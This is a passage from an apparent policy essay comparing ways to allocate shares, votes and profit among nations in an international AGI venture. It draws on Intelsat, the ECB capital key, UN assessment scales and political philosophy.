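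Whether the United States or China will lead in AI is probably still uncertain enough for insurance to be worth something to both. Their lead over most other countries is much less uncertain. Portugal and Ghana are very unlikely to become the world's leading AI economy, so the leader has little reason to buy insurance against that outcome. It might still grant such states fixed shares for other reasons. MacAskill mentions cost-sharing, access to talent and a secure supply of chips, but many poor countries have little of these to offer.

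### Lock-in and the climate lists

Fixed shares continue to reflect the bargaining power each country had at founding. Fixing them also makes the founding negotiation harder, because each percentage point may matter for decades.

The UN's climate convention shows how categories set at founding can become outdated. Its Annex II lists the richer countries that have to help pay for climate measures in poorer ones (United Nations, 1992). Dialogue Earth explains that the list reflects membership in 1992 of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. No country has joined Annex II since. South Korea is now an advanced economy and China an upper-middle-income one, but neither has the same duty to pay.

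The lists were meant to apply a principle that would allow for change. ODI's *The new collective quantified goal and sources of funding* says the duty to pay comes from the idea that countries have common responsibilities but different capabilities and circumstances. Those capabilities have changed a lot since 1992. China now produces 29% of global emissions, according to South China Morning Post's *Is it time for ‘developing’ China to start funding UN climate aid?*, but as a developing country it does not have to pay into UN climate funds.

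Voluntary payments have made up some of the difference. Dialogue Earth cites a World Resources Institute estimate that 14 major countries outside Annex II provided more than $102 billion from 2013 to 2023. They gave over $17 billion in 2023, when developed countries gave $132.8 billion. Actual payments have therefore changed more than the legal duty to pay. Countries outside Annex II can choose to contribute, and have little reason to make their contributions compulsory.

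Members of an AI venture whose large shares had become outdated would have a similar reason to resist revision. They could voluntarily give away part of their profit, but poorer members could not count on it. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will want to require near-unanimity before a group can change established property rights, because they fear confiscation. They also expect bargaining to become much harder near unanimity, since each person can hold out for a better deal. If fixed shares are hard enough to change that members can trust them as insurance, they will also be hard to correct.

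### Fair starts and later outcomes

Fairness at founding would not by itself justify keeping the shares fixed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised what he called starting-gate theories, which require equality at the beginning and then accept whatever the market produces. In *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981), he imagines castaways who divide an island's resources through an auction in which everyone has equal bidding power. He argues that if justice requires an equal auction when they land, it must also require new ones from time to time, because if it permits unequal market outcomes later, it is hard to see why the start had to be equal.

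Anyone who defends fixed shares by appealing to equality faces a serious problem. Suppose the founding countries receive equal shares because no country deserves its good or bad luck with AI. Ten years later, luck has made some of them rich and others poor, and the same reason now supports helping the poor ones. Fixed shares still divide the venture's profit equally every year, so they are less exposed to this objection than a one-time cash payment, but they do nothing about inequality in the rest of the economy.

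Dworkin's own solution also relies on insurance. Notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explain that he would base compensation for a disability on how much cover the average person would have bought if nobody knew who had it. The state would then collect the premiums and pay benefits to people with the disability. An AI venture that followed this approach would pay more to countries that fell behind, rather than giving every country the same share whatever happened.

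Dworkin would not compensate people for everything, though. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he thinks conservatives are right to hold individuals largely responsible for their own fates. A country that gained from decades of investment might therefore deserve to keep more of its gains than a country that was simply lucky. Investment and luck are hard to separate in AI, because the leading country will probably have had both.

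Robert Nozick gives a better defence of keeping the founding shares in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that people are entitled to what they hold if they acquired it justly or received it through voluntary transfers, however unequal the result. In his best-known example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the original distribution was fair and everyone paid willingly, the new one is fair too.

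On this view, countries that bought their shares on fair terms may keep them even if their economies later diverge, and a majority that took shares away without consent would be violating their rights. But this argument supports keeping agreements more than it supports fixed shares in particular, since it would equally protect a GDP key that members had freely agreed to at founding. It also requires the founding to be just, and the Forethought note itself describes its group of founders as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

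### Late joiners, new states and growing populations

Both philosophers were writing about individuals, while a country's population changes from one generation to the next. Suppose two countries with equal populations each hold 10% of the venture. If one population grows by 2.5% a year and the other shrinks by 0.5%, after 30 years each citizen of the shrinking country will have a claim to 2.4 times as much profit as each citizen of the growing one. Most people in the growing country will have been children, or not yet born, when their government signed.

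Countries that join late may find that the founders already own everything. The venture could issue new shares for them. If a newcomer received 10% of the enlarged total, a founder's 25% would fall to 22.5%, and the founders' shares would keep the same proportions to one another. The founders would lose no value if the newcomer paid the current price. But a country too poor to join at the start might find the price ten times higher by the time it could afford to join.

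Reserving some equity at founding avoids this dilution. MacAskill's plan reserves a tenth for states in good standing, which helps countries that cannot pay, and 23% for later buyers, including companies worth more than $1 trillion. Even 23% could be too small for a major latecomer. MacAskill hopes that China will join, but if it bought all 23%, it would still own less than half as much as the United States. The founders could reserve more, but they would then raise less money or hold smaller shares themselves.

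States can also split. According to the publisher's notes to the climate convention, Croatia and the Czech Republic entered Annex I only through an amendment that took effect in August 1998, more than five years after Czechoslovakia had broken up. An AI venture could avoid such delays with a rule that successor states divide the old share by population unless they agree otherwise. It would need a separate rule for any equity distributed equally per country, as 5% is in MacAskill's plan, because a state that split in two would otherwise receive two portions.

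A reserve and a succession rule do not help an existing member whose population or economy has outgrown its share. The founders could address this by fixing the shares for a limited term, but its length is hard to choose. MacAskill's interim treaty would end by 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, perhaps before the venture had paid out much of its profit. An expiry date can also turn gradual changes among members into a sudden loss for some of them. In the four-member example, switching to a GDP key after ten years of fixed shares would almost halve each slow member's holding in one step.

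## The case for recomputing shares by formula

Members that recompute their key at regular intervals avoid a jump of that size, because shares move a little at a time. Supporters of recomputing also argue more broadly that ownership and votes should follow each member's current weight in the world economy rather than its weight when it signed.

### Present weight and present means

The World Bank has long accepted the principle that members' subscriptions "should reflect their relative position in the world economy", a rule quoted in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025). Developing countries' share of world income at market exchange rates rose from about 14% in the early 1990s to nearly 32% in 2013. If the Bank had fixed shares by income in the early 1990s, developing countries would have held less than half the share their economies justified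 in 2013.

Recomputing shares by formula can help a poor country that grows faster than the other members, as well as a rich one that pulls ahead. Suppose a member starts with 5% of the members' combined GDP and grows 8% a year while the others grow 3%. After 20 years it produces 12% of the total. A formula based on GDP would raise its share of the venture to 12%, while fixed shares would leave it at 5%.

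The poor country can lose this benefit if another member grows much faster. If that member started with 25% of combined GDP and grew 20% a year, the poor country's share under a GDP key would fall to about 4% in ten years, even though the poor country's economy had more than doubled. A fixed key would then serve it better. The catch-up argument is therefore strongest if AI helps many poor economies grow, and it fails if most of the growth goes to one rich economy.

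Supporters also want each member's costs to reflect its current ability to pay. In the four-member example, when members split capital calls by fixed shares, each slow member ended up paying 4.6 times as large a fraction of its GDP as the leader did. If they split the calls by shares recomputed from GDP, every member would pay the same fraction.

Members that pay more usually want more influence. The political scientist Lipscy notes in *Renegotiating the World Order* that Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the United Nations' regular budget in 2010 but had no permanent seats on the Security Council. China and Russia, which have permanent seats, together paid less than 5%.

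The argument seems stronger for votes and costs than for profit. A development bank relies on members that can supply capital now, so it makes sense to base their shares on their present means. An AI venture's profit would partly be a return on money and talent that members had supplied years earlier. A country that has since grown rich did not necessarily supply more of either. Supporters can reply that the country would have to buy its extra shares, but whether that answers the objection depends on the price.

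### Members that leave or build rivals

If a venture ignored a member's growing weight, that member might leave. Brazil announced in 1926 that it would leave the League of Nations, which had proposed a permanent Council seat for Germany and refused one to Brazil, and it never returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in 1984 and stayed away for nearly twenty years. It had paid the largest part of the budget but had one vote like every other member, and the other members had rejected its proposals to give major contributors more say.

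Neither country got what it wanted by leaving, at least not quickly. Japan did better by staying and bargaining. In the early 1980s it demanded votes in line with its position as the world's second-largest economy, and threatened to withhold money from the IMF and the World Bank. It achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank than at the IMF.

Lipscy explains the difference by the alternatives open to a dissatisfied member. Many organisations can distribute development aid, so a country can credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere, but a global financial crisis is easier to manage through a single institution with nearly universal membership. Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* tests this idea by comparing the two institutions, which have the same members. Rival development banks have also appeared, and Magunna's *Institutional Drift* attributes the growing interest in them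 partly to non-Western countries' lack of influence in the IMF and the World Bank, where reviews of members' shares have stalled.

An AI venture could resemble either institution. Few members could build an alternative if each new model needed a trillion-dollar training run, but leaving would be easier if companies and governments outside the venture were only months behind. Exit terms would matter too. When the United Kingdom left the European Union, the ECB (2020) said it would repay the Bank of England the €58 million of capital that the Bank had paid in. A state that got back only what it had paid into a successful AI venture would give up most of its gains.

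The leader would probably be the member best able to leave, since it would have the strongest companies and the fastest-growing tax revenue. It might therefore win extra shares in a negotiation even without a formula. A poor country that had doubled its weight from 1% to 2% would have little bargaining power, so it would gain more from a formula that increased its share automatically.

### How the ECB recomputes its key

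The clearest example of such a rule is the ECB's capital key, which is recalculated every five years based half on population and half on GDP. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 July 2003 on the statistical data* (2003) specifies which years' data the European Commission must supply and the use of market exchange rates to compare GDP.

These rules make the key much less current than its supporters' argument might suggest. The key that took effect in January 2024 uses population from 2021 and GDP from 2016 to 2020. If it lasts until the end of 2028, its GDP data will be more than ten years old on average by then. In the four-member example, a key with the same formula and delays would give the leader only 32% in the tenth year, when it would produce 61% of the members' GDP. The slow members might welcome the delay, but the leader could reasonably complain that the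 key did not reflect its current weight.

In the 2024 adjustment of national central banks' shares in the ECB's capital, 17 shares rose, nine fell and one stayed the same (ECB, 2023). Germany's share rose from 21.44% to 21.77%, and Italy's fell from 13.82% to 13.10%. Ireland's rose most, partly because of how foreign companies' profits are counted in GDP. The ECB's total capital remained about €10.8 billion, because the banks only transferred shares among themselves.

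Several poorer countries that were catching up gained shares, including Estonia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Latvia's share did not change and Bulgaria's fell slightly, probably because their populations were shrinking. Greece, where growth had been weak, lost about 8% of its share. The ECB's key therefore helps countries that catch up but reduces the shares of relatively poor countries that don't.

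None of this changed the votes on interest rates, which the governors cast in rotation. GDP and the size of each country's financial sector determine which five governors vote most often, about four fifths of the time, and the 2024 recalculation left that group unchanged. Italy's share of the capital could therefore fall without reducing its influence over monetary policy, which probably makes an automatic rule easier to accept.

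The amounts at stake were also small. Only 1.24% of the ECB's capital changed hands in 2024, whereas the leader in the four-member example gains 17 percentage points in the first five years alone. The European Union can also enforce its rule, since the ECB can sue a national central bank in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to meet its obligations. The founding states of a global AI venture would have to create a court with similar powers, or trust members to give up the shares they lose under the formula.

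### What central banks paid for their new shares

The central banks paid for the transferred shares in two parts, the first at face value under the ECB's *Decision (EU) 2023/2817 of the European Central Bank* (2023). Germany's Bundesbank paid €36.3 million for its extra capital, and Italy's central bank received €77.6 million for the capital it gave up.

Central banks whose shares in the ECB rose would have paid far too little if they had paid only face value. At the end of 2023, the ECB's members had paid up €8.9 billion of capital, but its accounts also showed €37.1 billion in unrealised gains, mostly on gold. After subtracting a loss of €1.3 billion, the ECB had about €35.8 billion of value on top of the paid-up capital. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2023/2818 of the European Central Bank* (2023) required euro-area central banks with rising shares to pay for their larger part of this sum, on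 grounds of fairness, equal treatment and legitimate expectations.

The second payment equals the change in a bank's share of the euro-area total, multiplied by the accumulated value. The Bundesbank's share of that total rose by 0.48 percentage points, so it owed about €172 million, nearly five times what it paid at face value. Its annual accounts for 2024 show an increase of that size. The table applies the same calculation to several other central banks.

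| Central bank of | Share before | Share from January 2024 | Payment for capital | Payment for accumulated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21.44% | 21.77% | Paid €36.3m | Paid €172m |
| Italy | 13.82% | 13.10% | Received €77.6m | Received €298m |
| Greece | 2.01% | 1.85% | Received €17.8m | Received €70m |
| Estonia | 0.23% | 0.24% | Paid €1.6m | Paid €6.7m |
| Lithuania | 0.47% | 0.48% | Paid €1.3m | Paid €5.8m |
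| Romania | 2.83% | 2.89% | Paid €0.2m | None |

Under the same rule, if the ECB's accumulated losses had exceeded its reserves and gains, the banks with falling shares would have paid those with rising shares to take on part of the losses. A larger share can also be a burden in later years. The ECB made another loss in 2024 and distributed no profit, and the Bundesbank expects the losses carried forward to reduce its future results.

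### The transfer price in an AI venture

The same choice of price could involve far larger sums in an AI venture. Suppose the four members in the running example pay in a total of 100 at founding, and the venture is worth 10,000 after ten years. The members then apply a GDP key for the first time, and the leader's share rises from 25% to 61%. The leader would pay 36 for the extra 36 percentage points at founding value, or 3,600 at current value.

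If shares change hands at founding value, the leader pays 36 for shares worth 3,600. Each slow member gives up 12 percentage points and is left with 13% of the venture, worth 1,300, plus 12 in cash. With fixed shares it would have held 2,500, so the recalculation has taken almost half its wealth in the venture.

If the leader buys the shares at current value, each slow member receives 1,200 in cash and still has 2,500 in total. The leader gains control and a larger share of future gains, but the slow members keep their past gains. This answers much of the objection that a GDP key takes profit from those who paid for it. It also makes recomputing less attractive to the leader, which might prefer to keep 25% and spend the 3,600 at home.

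Members would have to agree on what the venture was worth, however. The ECB can value its gold from market prices, but much of an AI venture's value would lie in its models, its staff and the profit expected from them. Its balance sheet would leave out most of this value, so the ECB's method of adding reserves and revaluation gains to paid-up capital could set the price much too low. If the appraisers valued the venture at 9,900 instead of 10,000, the leader would save 36, as much as the whole price at founding value. An appraisal 30% too low would save it 1,080.

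A leader that held most of the votes could influence the choice of appraisers. The members could reduce this risk by selling a small part of the venture to outside investors shortly before each recalculation and using the sale price in the valuation. The shares sold could come from the 23% that MacAskill's plan reserves for later buyers, although companies might pay less per share because they would get no votes.

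The price also depends on how often members recalculate. Suppose they recalculate every year at current value, and the venture grows at a steady rate from 100 to 10,000 over the ten years. The leader pays only about 1,000 in total for the same 36 percentage points, because it buys most of them before the venture reaches its full value. The slow members receive a fair price each time but miss the later gains on the shares they sold. They would lose less if the early prices included some of the future growth.

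Italy's sale in 2024 had the same effect on a small scale. The ECB's unrealised gains rose by €13.6 billion that year, mainly because gold became more expensive. Italy's part of the increase would have been about €113 million larger with its old share, before allowing for the ECB's loss. Its part of that loss would also have been larger, so selling reduced both its risk and its possible gain.

### Whether poorer members could afford to buy

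Paying current value protects the sellers, but it could be hard on a poor country that is catching up. Under a GDP key, the cost relative to the size of the buyer's economy is:

price ÷ buyer's GDP = (1 − old share ÷ new share) × (venture's value ÷ members' combined GDP)

The first factor is 58% for the poor member that rose from 5% to 12% of combined GDP. A single recalculation after 20 years therefore costs that member 5.8% of its GDP if the venture is worth a tenth of the members' combined GDP, and 58% if the venture is worth as much as their combined GDP. A government that collected a fifth of GDP in taxes would need almost three years' revenue to pay the larger amount.

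The ECB's experience provides little evidence about such a case. Estonia paid about €8 million in total, roughly 0.02% of its yearly GDP, because the ECB's capital and accumulated value equalled only about 0.3% of the euro area's GDP. A successful AI venture might be worth hundreds of times as much relative to its members' economies.

Recalculating every year would spread the cost. In the first year, the poor member's share would rise by about 4.6%, from 5% to 5.2%. If the venture paid dividends worth 5% of its value each year, the member could buy the extra shares with its dividends, but it would have almost none of them left. A young AI venture might also reinvest all its profit and pay no dividend for years.

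The venture could also accept partial payment for new shares. When the ECB raised Romania's subscribed capital by €6.5 million in 2024, Romania paid only about €0.24 million. Romania is outside the euro and gets none of the ECB's profit. An AI venture could similarly give a poor member its extra votes at once, but pay dividends on the new shares only after the member had paid for them.

Members could also make the purchase optional. Vestergaard and Wade note that World Bank members may decline the shares allotted to them. This option would protect a poor country from a bill it couldn't pay, but if the country declined, its share would stay small even after its economy had grown. Shares would therefore track economic weight more closely for members that can afford to buy them than for those that can't.

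The founders could instead charge poor members less than the leader. In the venture worth 10,000, the poor member's extra seven points would cost 700 at current value and 7 at founding value. The lower price would cost the other members 693 of their past gains, about 7% of the venture's value, so they would have to regard the discount as aid.

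## The case for provisional shares and a later renegotiation

Founders who cannot agree on a formula, or on the price of shares that change hands, can postpone both decisions. They start the venture on terms the strongest member accepts and commit to negotiating lasting terms once they know more. The strongest member controls the venture in its early years, while the others join sooner and can bargain again later.

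The main attraction of provisional shares is that founders can agree on them faster, because there is less to fight over when shares are not permanent. The founders also know little at the start about what the venture will earn, so they might write better terms after a few years of operation. Intelsat, the satellite body on which MacAskill models his plan, began with provisional terms, which its members later replaced with very different ones.

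### The interim agreement of 1964

A US law of August 1962 provided for COMSAT, a private company that would build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries reached an interim agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this speed partly to the small number of negotiators. American officials kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to want one vote each.

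Each member's quota determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based quotas on expected telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which increased the American figure.

Sources differ on the initial American quota. Forethought gives 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The annex to UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0%, followed by the United Kingdom with 8.4% and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Countries that were not on the original list could receive at most 17% in total, and the existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The American quota could therefore fall to 83% of its starting level, which is 50.6% if it started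 at 61.0% but only 49.9%, short of a majority, if it started at 60.1%. The 60.1% figure is therefore probably 61.0% with two digits swapped. The treaty sets no explicit minimum for the United States, but the 17% limit implies one.

With a majority of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary decision alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellites, it needed partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, some of these decisions required only an additional 8.5%, which those three countries could supply without Europe.

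In return, the United States accepted a timetable for lasting terms. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options by the start of 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The members had to seek a definitive agreement that would take effect by 1 January 1970, protect their investments and give all of them a chance to contribute to policy. But they didn't have to reach one, and the interim terms would continue until new ones replaced them.

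Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore hoped to bargain from a stronger position later, while the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and could serve developing countries through cheaper ground stations. They got them, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969.

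### The renegotiation

By the time talks opened in February 1969, new members had reduced the American quota to about 53%. European aerospace companies had complained that their countries supplied 28% of Intelsat's capital but received less than 4% of its spending. France and West Germany were also planning their own regional satellite system.

The second conference, in 1970, was close to failure when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. Under it, no member would cast more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT would gradually hand management of the system to Intelsat's own staff. The members agreed on a text in May 1971.

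The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, about three years late. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), it first needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement and kept its majority under the interim terms. It gave up that majority although it had no legal obligation to.

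The 40% limit applied to votes, not ownership. If a member was entitled to 52% of the votes on a board of 20 governors, the other 19 would split the extra 12 percentage points equally, gaining about 0.6 points each. The United States also lost its veto. Important decisions could pass with two thirds of the votes, which a member with 40% could prevent, but they could also pass if all but three governors agreed, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

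### Shares that followed use

The renegotiation replaced provisional shares with shares that were regularly recalculated according to use. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each member's investment share equaled its percentage of all members' satellite use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months. It recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left. Every member kept a share of at least 0.05%, even if it made no calls.

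Members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell, at a price based on Intelsat's accounts:

value of Intelsat = original cost of its assets − amortisation − debts ± return on capital underpaid or overpaid

Amortisation is the part of an asset's cost that the accounts have already written off. Suppose Intelsat's satellites and other assets had cost $500 million, and it had written off $200 million of that, owed $50 million and had paid members' returns in full. Its value for this purpose would be $250 million, and a member whose share rose from 3% to 4% would pay $2.5 million. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) uses the same two percentages to explain how members would buy their first use-based shares.

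A member that did not want to pay for a larger share could ask to keep its old one, but only if other members were willing to take more.

This price was reasonable for Intelsat because its charges were supposed to cover its costs plus a return close to the world market rate, with an allowance for risk. A share was therefore worth roughly what its underlying assets had cost. In an AI venture, the same rule could price shares much too low, as could the ECB's method.

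Tying ownership to use also meant that high charges moved little money between members. If charges produced a surplus of $100 million, a member with 20% of the use paid $20 million of it and got $20 million back as an owner. Shares based on AI use would likewise return to each country the profit made from its own users, so they would do little for countries that used little AI and had joined to share in gains made elsewhere.

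### How the American share moved afterwards

COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), its annual report to American regulators, gives the American investment share as 21.9% in March 1992, 21.8% in 1993 and 20.2% in 1994. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put it at 19% in 1996. The share had therefore fallen by more than two thirds within 32 years, but was still the largest of any member.

The amounts were modest. Intelsat reported owners' equity of about $1.69 billion at the end of 1993. If the treaty valuation was similar, COMSAT received about $27 million when its share fell by 1.6 percentage points in March 1994.

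This decline reflected traffic moving to other networks, not American weakness in satellites. American regulators authorised rival systems in 1985, and undersea fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Each call that moved reduced the American share of Intelsat's use, even if an American company owned the other network. A leader in AI could similarly move its users to its own systems and let its share of a use-based venture fall.

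The United States also had influence that its votes did not reflect. According to a US Senate report, the bill S. 376 would withhold direct access to the American market until Intelsat became a private company. Intelsat privatized in 2001. Lockheed Martin, which had bought COMSAT, then held 24% of the company, according to SpaceNews.

### A deadline after AGI

MacAskill's draft treaty follows the same two-stage approach, with final arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. According to Forethought, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, if necessary. A leader that wanted to keep its interim majority would then have a reason to argue that AGI had not arrived.

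Five years might also be far too long. MacAskill considers a scenario in which AI doubles an economy's size every year, making it 32 times as large by the deadline. In the four-member example, with the other economies still growing at 3%, the leader would then produce about 90% of the members' combined GDP. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to expect something milder, comparable to electricity or the internet. At the 20% growth rate used earlier, the leader would produce 42% of combined GDP after five years, and the other members would still have considerable bargaining power.

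The clause sets a deadline but does not specify the shares that would apply if the members missed it. Intelsat's members missed their deadline by three years, and the old terms stayed in force in the meantime.

### The commitment problem

A leading country may sincerely promise to share the gains from AI and later find that it no longer needs the countries it made the promise to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon and Robert Powell used the idea to explain why states sometimes fight wars that a bargain could have prevented. A state growing stronger cannot credibly promise to be generous later, so its rival may attack while it still has a chance of winning. Powell emphasised large, rapid shifts in power, which AGI might bring.

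Suppose a leading country agrees at founding to accept 40% of a venture's profit after AGI. By then most of the venture's data centres and staff are on its territory, and it could keep 85% of the profit by taking them over. Breaking the promise would gain it 45 percentage points, so it has a financial reason to keep the promise only if a breach would cost it more, for instance through lost chip supplies, closed markets or damage to its reputation. The other members can foresee this, so they will give the promise little weight when deciding whether to join.

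A leading country could break an agreement with fixed shares too. With a fixed 52%, it would gain 33 percentage points by taking over the venture, and it could refuse to pay the others. If a formula based on GDP gave it 61%, it would gain 24 points. A larger share gives the leader less reason to break the agreement, but it also makes the agreement worth less to everyone else.

Provisional shares are still weaker than fixed ones in one respect. The leader would have to break the treaty openly to escape fixed shares, but it could escape a promise of better terms later just by rejecting each proposal as unreasonable, which would probably do less harm to its reputation.

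Waiting also removes the insurance that made fixed shares attractive. In the earlier example of two countries with an equal chance of winning, each valued fixed halves at 137 and a GDP key at 120. Suppose instead that they postpone the division, and the winner uses its position to take 90 of the venture's profit of 100. The winner then ends with an income of 250 and the loser with 50, and at the start each country would value that gamble at only 112.

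Intelsat's members largely avoided this problem because they expected power to move away from the leader. The United States traded later influence for control of the early decisions, and the Europeans could expect to be stronger when talks began. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows over time. A rising leader might still be happy to promise talks because it could expect to do well in them, so the other members would need a promise about the result.

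### What a leader would still need from others

In the 1960s the United States could have paid for a satellite system alone, but it needed other countries' cooperation to make much use of one. An international satellite call requires a ground station at each end, so other governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. The United States also needed their votes to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, because each country had one vote in the body that allocated frequencies. A large part of the system's purpose was to win friends in the Cold War, and imposing it on other countries would have defeated that purpose.

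The stakes were also small. The founders budgeted $200 million for the system, including $122 million from the United States. The United States had already obtained the type of satellite it wanted, and members that took over its shares paid for them. It had much less to lose by giving up its majority than by risking a European departure.

AGI would be useful to the leading country even if no other country took part. Several of MacAskill's reasons for the United States to join would also weaken after AGI. Partners can share the cost of training a model, but once they have paid, the leading country no longer needs their money for that model. Foreign researchers are valuable while people do the research, but AGI could do their work more cheaply.

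The leader would probably still want foreign markets, raw materials and peace. Other countries could threaten to close their markets or, in the extreme cases MacAskill mentions, to attack data centres. Carrying out these threats would also hurt the countries that made them, and a country that depended on the leader's AI for its medicine or defence might hesitate. Intelsat shows that a leader may give up control when it needs willing partners, but it gives little evidence of what a leader would do if it could manage without them.

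### Shared control of the machines

One reply to the commitment problem is to keep the leading country from ever having everything it needs on its own territory. In MacAskill's plan, half the data centres are outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries have access to switches that can shut the centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and give each founder a part. At least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

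This could greatly change the leader's incentive to break away. If profit were proportional to computing capacity, a leader that seized the half on its own territory would earn at most 50% of the former profit. It was already receiving 52%, so it would have no reason to leave. But if the alternative was a renegotiated share of 40%, it could still gain up to 10 points by leaving.

The protection may also fail in practice. Running a model normally requires decrypted weights on the machines, and a government that controlled the building might copy them. It could also build new data centres to replace those it had lost. The threat to use the switches would be most credible after the leader had stopped paying, because the other members would then have little income to lose by using them. But if each founder could use them alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project over any dispute.

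### Control of the chip supply

The United States depends on other countries more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought calls two companies currently irreplaceable: TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes equipment that chipmakers need. MacAskill's plan makes the Netherlands a founder but leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join, so one of the most important suppliers would have no founder's vote to defend.

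A cut in chip supply could hurt the leader quickly if AI was growing fast. If the leader planned to double its computing capacity every year, then after one year without new chips it would have only half the capacity it had planned, and after two years a quarter. But it could keep using the chips it already had, and these might be enough to develop AGI or to help its engineers build a domestic chip industry. The other members would therefore do better to settle the later shares while the leader still needed their supplies than to rely on threatening to cut them off five years after AGI.

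### A default share if talks fail

The founders could also specify in the treaty which shares apply if they miss the deadline. Intelsat's default was to keep the existing arrangement, so delay helped the United States. If the treaty expired instead, the leading country would probably still benefit, because it would have the best chance of continuing alone.

Suppose instead that the leader starts with 52%, and its share falls to 40% on the deadline unless the members agree otherwise. The leader then has to offer something to keep its larger share, and it loses profit and votes for every month of delay after the deadline. The default could also be a formula, such as shares based on use, that takes effect automatically in the same way.

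A default share works only if the leading country would rather accept it than leave. A leader with half the data centres on its territory might earn 50% by leaving, so it would have a reason to reject a default of 40%. With only a third of them, it would earn about 33% by leaving and would do better to accept. The founders would have to agree at the start where to put the data centres, and the United States might refuse to host less than half, since MacAskill proposes giving it half partly to persuade it to join.

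## Clauses that limit concentration under a recomputed key

Members could hold the leader at 40% with a default share that takes effect when talks fail. They could also recompute shares regularly and write limits into the formula. In this fourth position, shares still follow economic weight, but the limits keep the leader below the 61% that an unlimited GDP key gives it after ten years in the four-member example.

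The table applies several such clauses to that example, in which the leader grows 20% a year and the other three members 3%.

| Rule | Leader's share at founding | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP key without limits | 25% | 61% | 88% |
| No member may hold more than 40% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| No share may change by more than a tenth per five-year review | 25% | 30% | 37% |
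| Half of each share fixed, half recomputed | 25% | 43% | 56% |
| Square root of GDP | 25% | 42% | 61% |
| GDP raised to the power of 0.95 | 25% | 59% | 86% |
| Half GDP, half population (leader has 4% of the population) | 14.5% | 32% | 46% |
| GDP data four to nine years old | 25% | 40% | 75% |

Several clauses that produce similar shares after ten years produce very different ones after twenty. The cap permanently limits the leading country's share, while using old data or square roots only delays its growth.

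### The United Nations' scale of assessments

The United Nations has tried most of these clauses in its scale of assessments, the key that divides its regular budget among its members. The General Assembly, where each country has one vote, sets the scale every three years on the advice of its expert Committee on Contributions. The United Nations' *Regular budget and working capital fund* lists the elements of the scale for 2025–2027.

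The committee starts with each country's share of world GNI, averaged over three and six years. It deducts an allowance for foreign debt from the income of developing countries. It then makes a larger deduction for any country whose income per person is below the world average:

deduction = 80% × (1 − country's income per person ÷ world average)

A country with half the average income therefore has 40% of its income disregarded. The last steps set a minimum payment of 0.001% of the budget for every country, and a maximum of 0.01% for each of the least developed countries and 22% for any other country. The remaining members make up the difference. Most countries above the income threshold now pay about 30% more than their share of world income, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024).

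This scale sets how much each member pays, so its discounts for poor countries would shrink their holdings if members copied it into an ownership key. Bangladesh has 0.445% of world income but pays only 0.010% of the UN budget. The income deduction alone could not cut its rate below a fifth of its income share, or 0.089%, and the ceiling for the least developed countries lowers it further to 0.010%. An ownership share of 0.010% would be less than a fortieth of what Bangladesh would get under a plain GNI key.

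The loss would extend beyond the poorest countries. In the scale for 2016–2018, the income deduction cut the combined share of 131 countries from 26.2% to 16.1%, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2017). If an ownership key used the same deduction, those ten percentage points would go to the richer members.

The venture could use the UN scale for capital calls and a GNI key for ownership. For each $1 trillion raised, Bangladesh would then pay $100 million and receive shares that cost $4.45 billion. The richer members would be providing a large subsidy, and they would have to agree to it as a subsidy.

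### Capping the leader's share

In the four-member example, a 40% cap would first limit the leader's share in the fifth year. By the tenth year, it would hold back 21 percentage points that the leader would otherwise receive under a GDP key, and the members would need a rule for what to do with those points.

The cap works only if the freed points go to someone else. If nobody receives them, the leader holds 40 of the remaining 79 points, just over half. If the venture divides them among the other three members, each rises from 13% to 20%.

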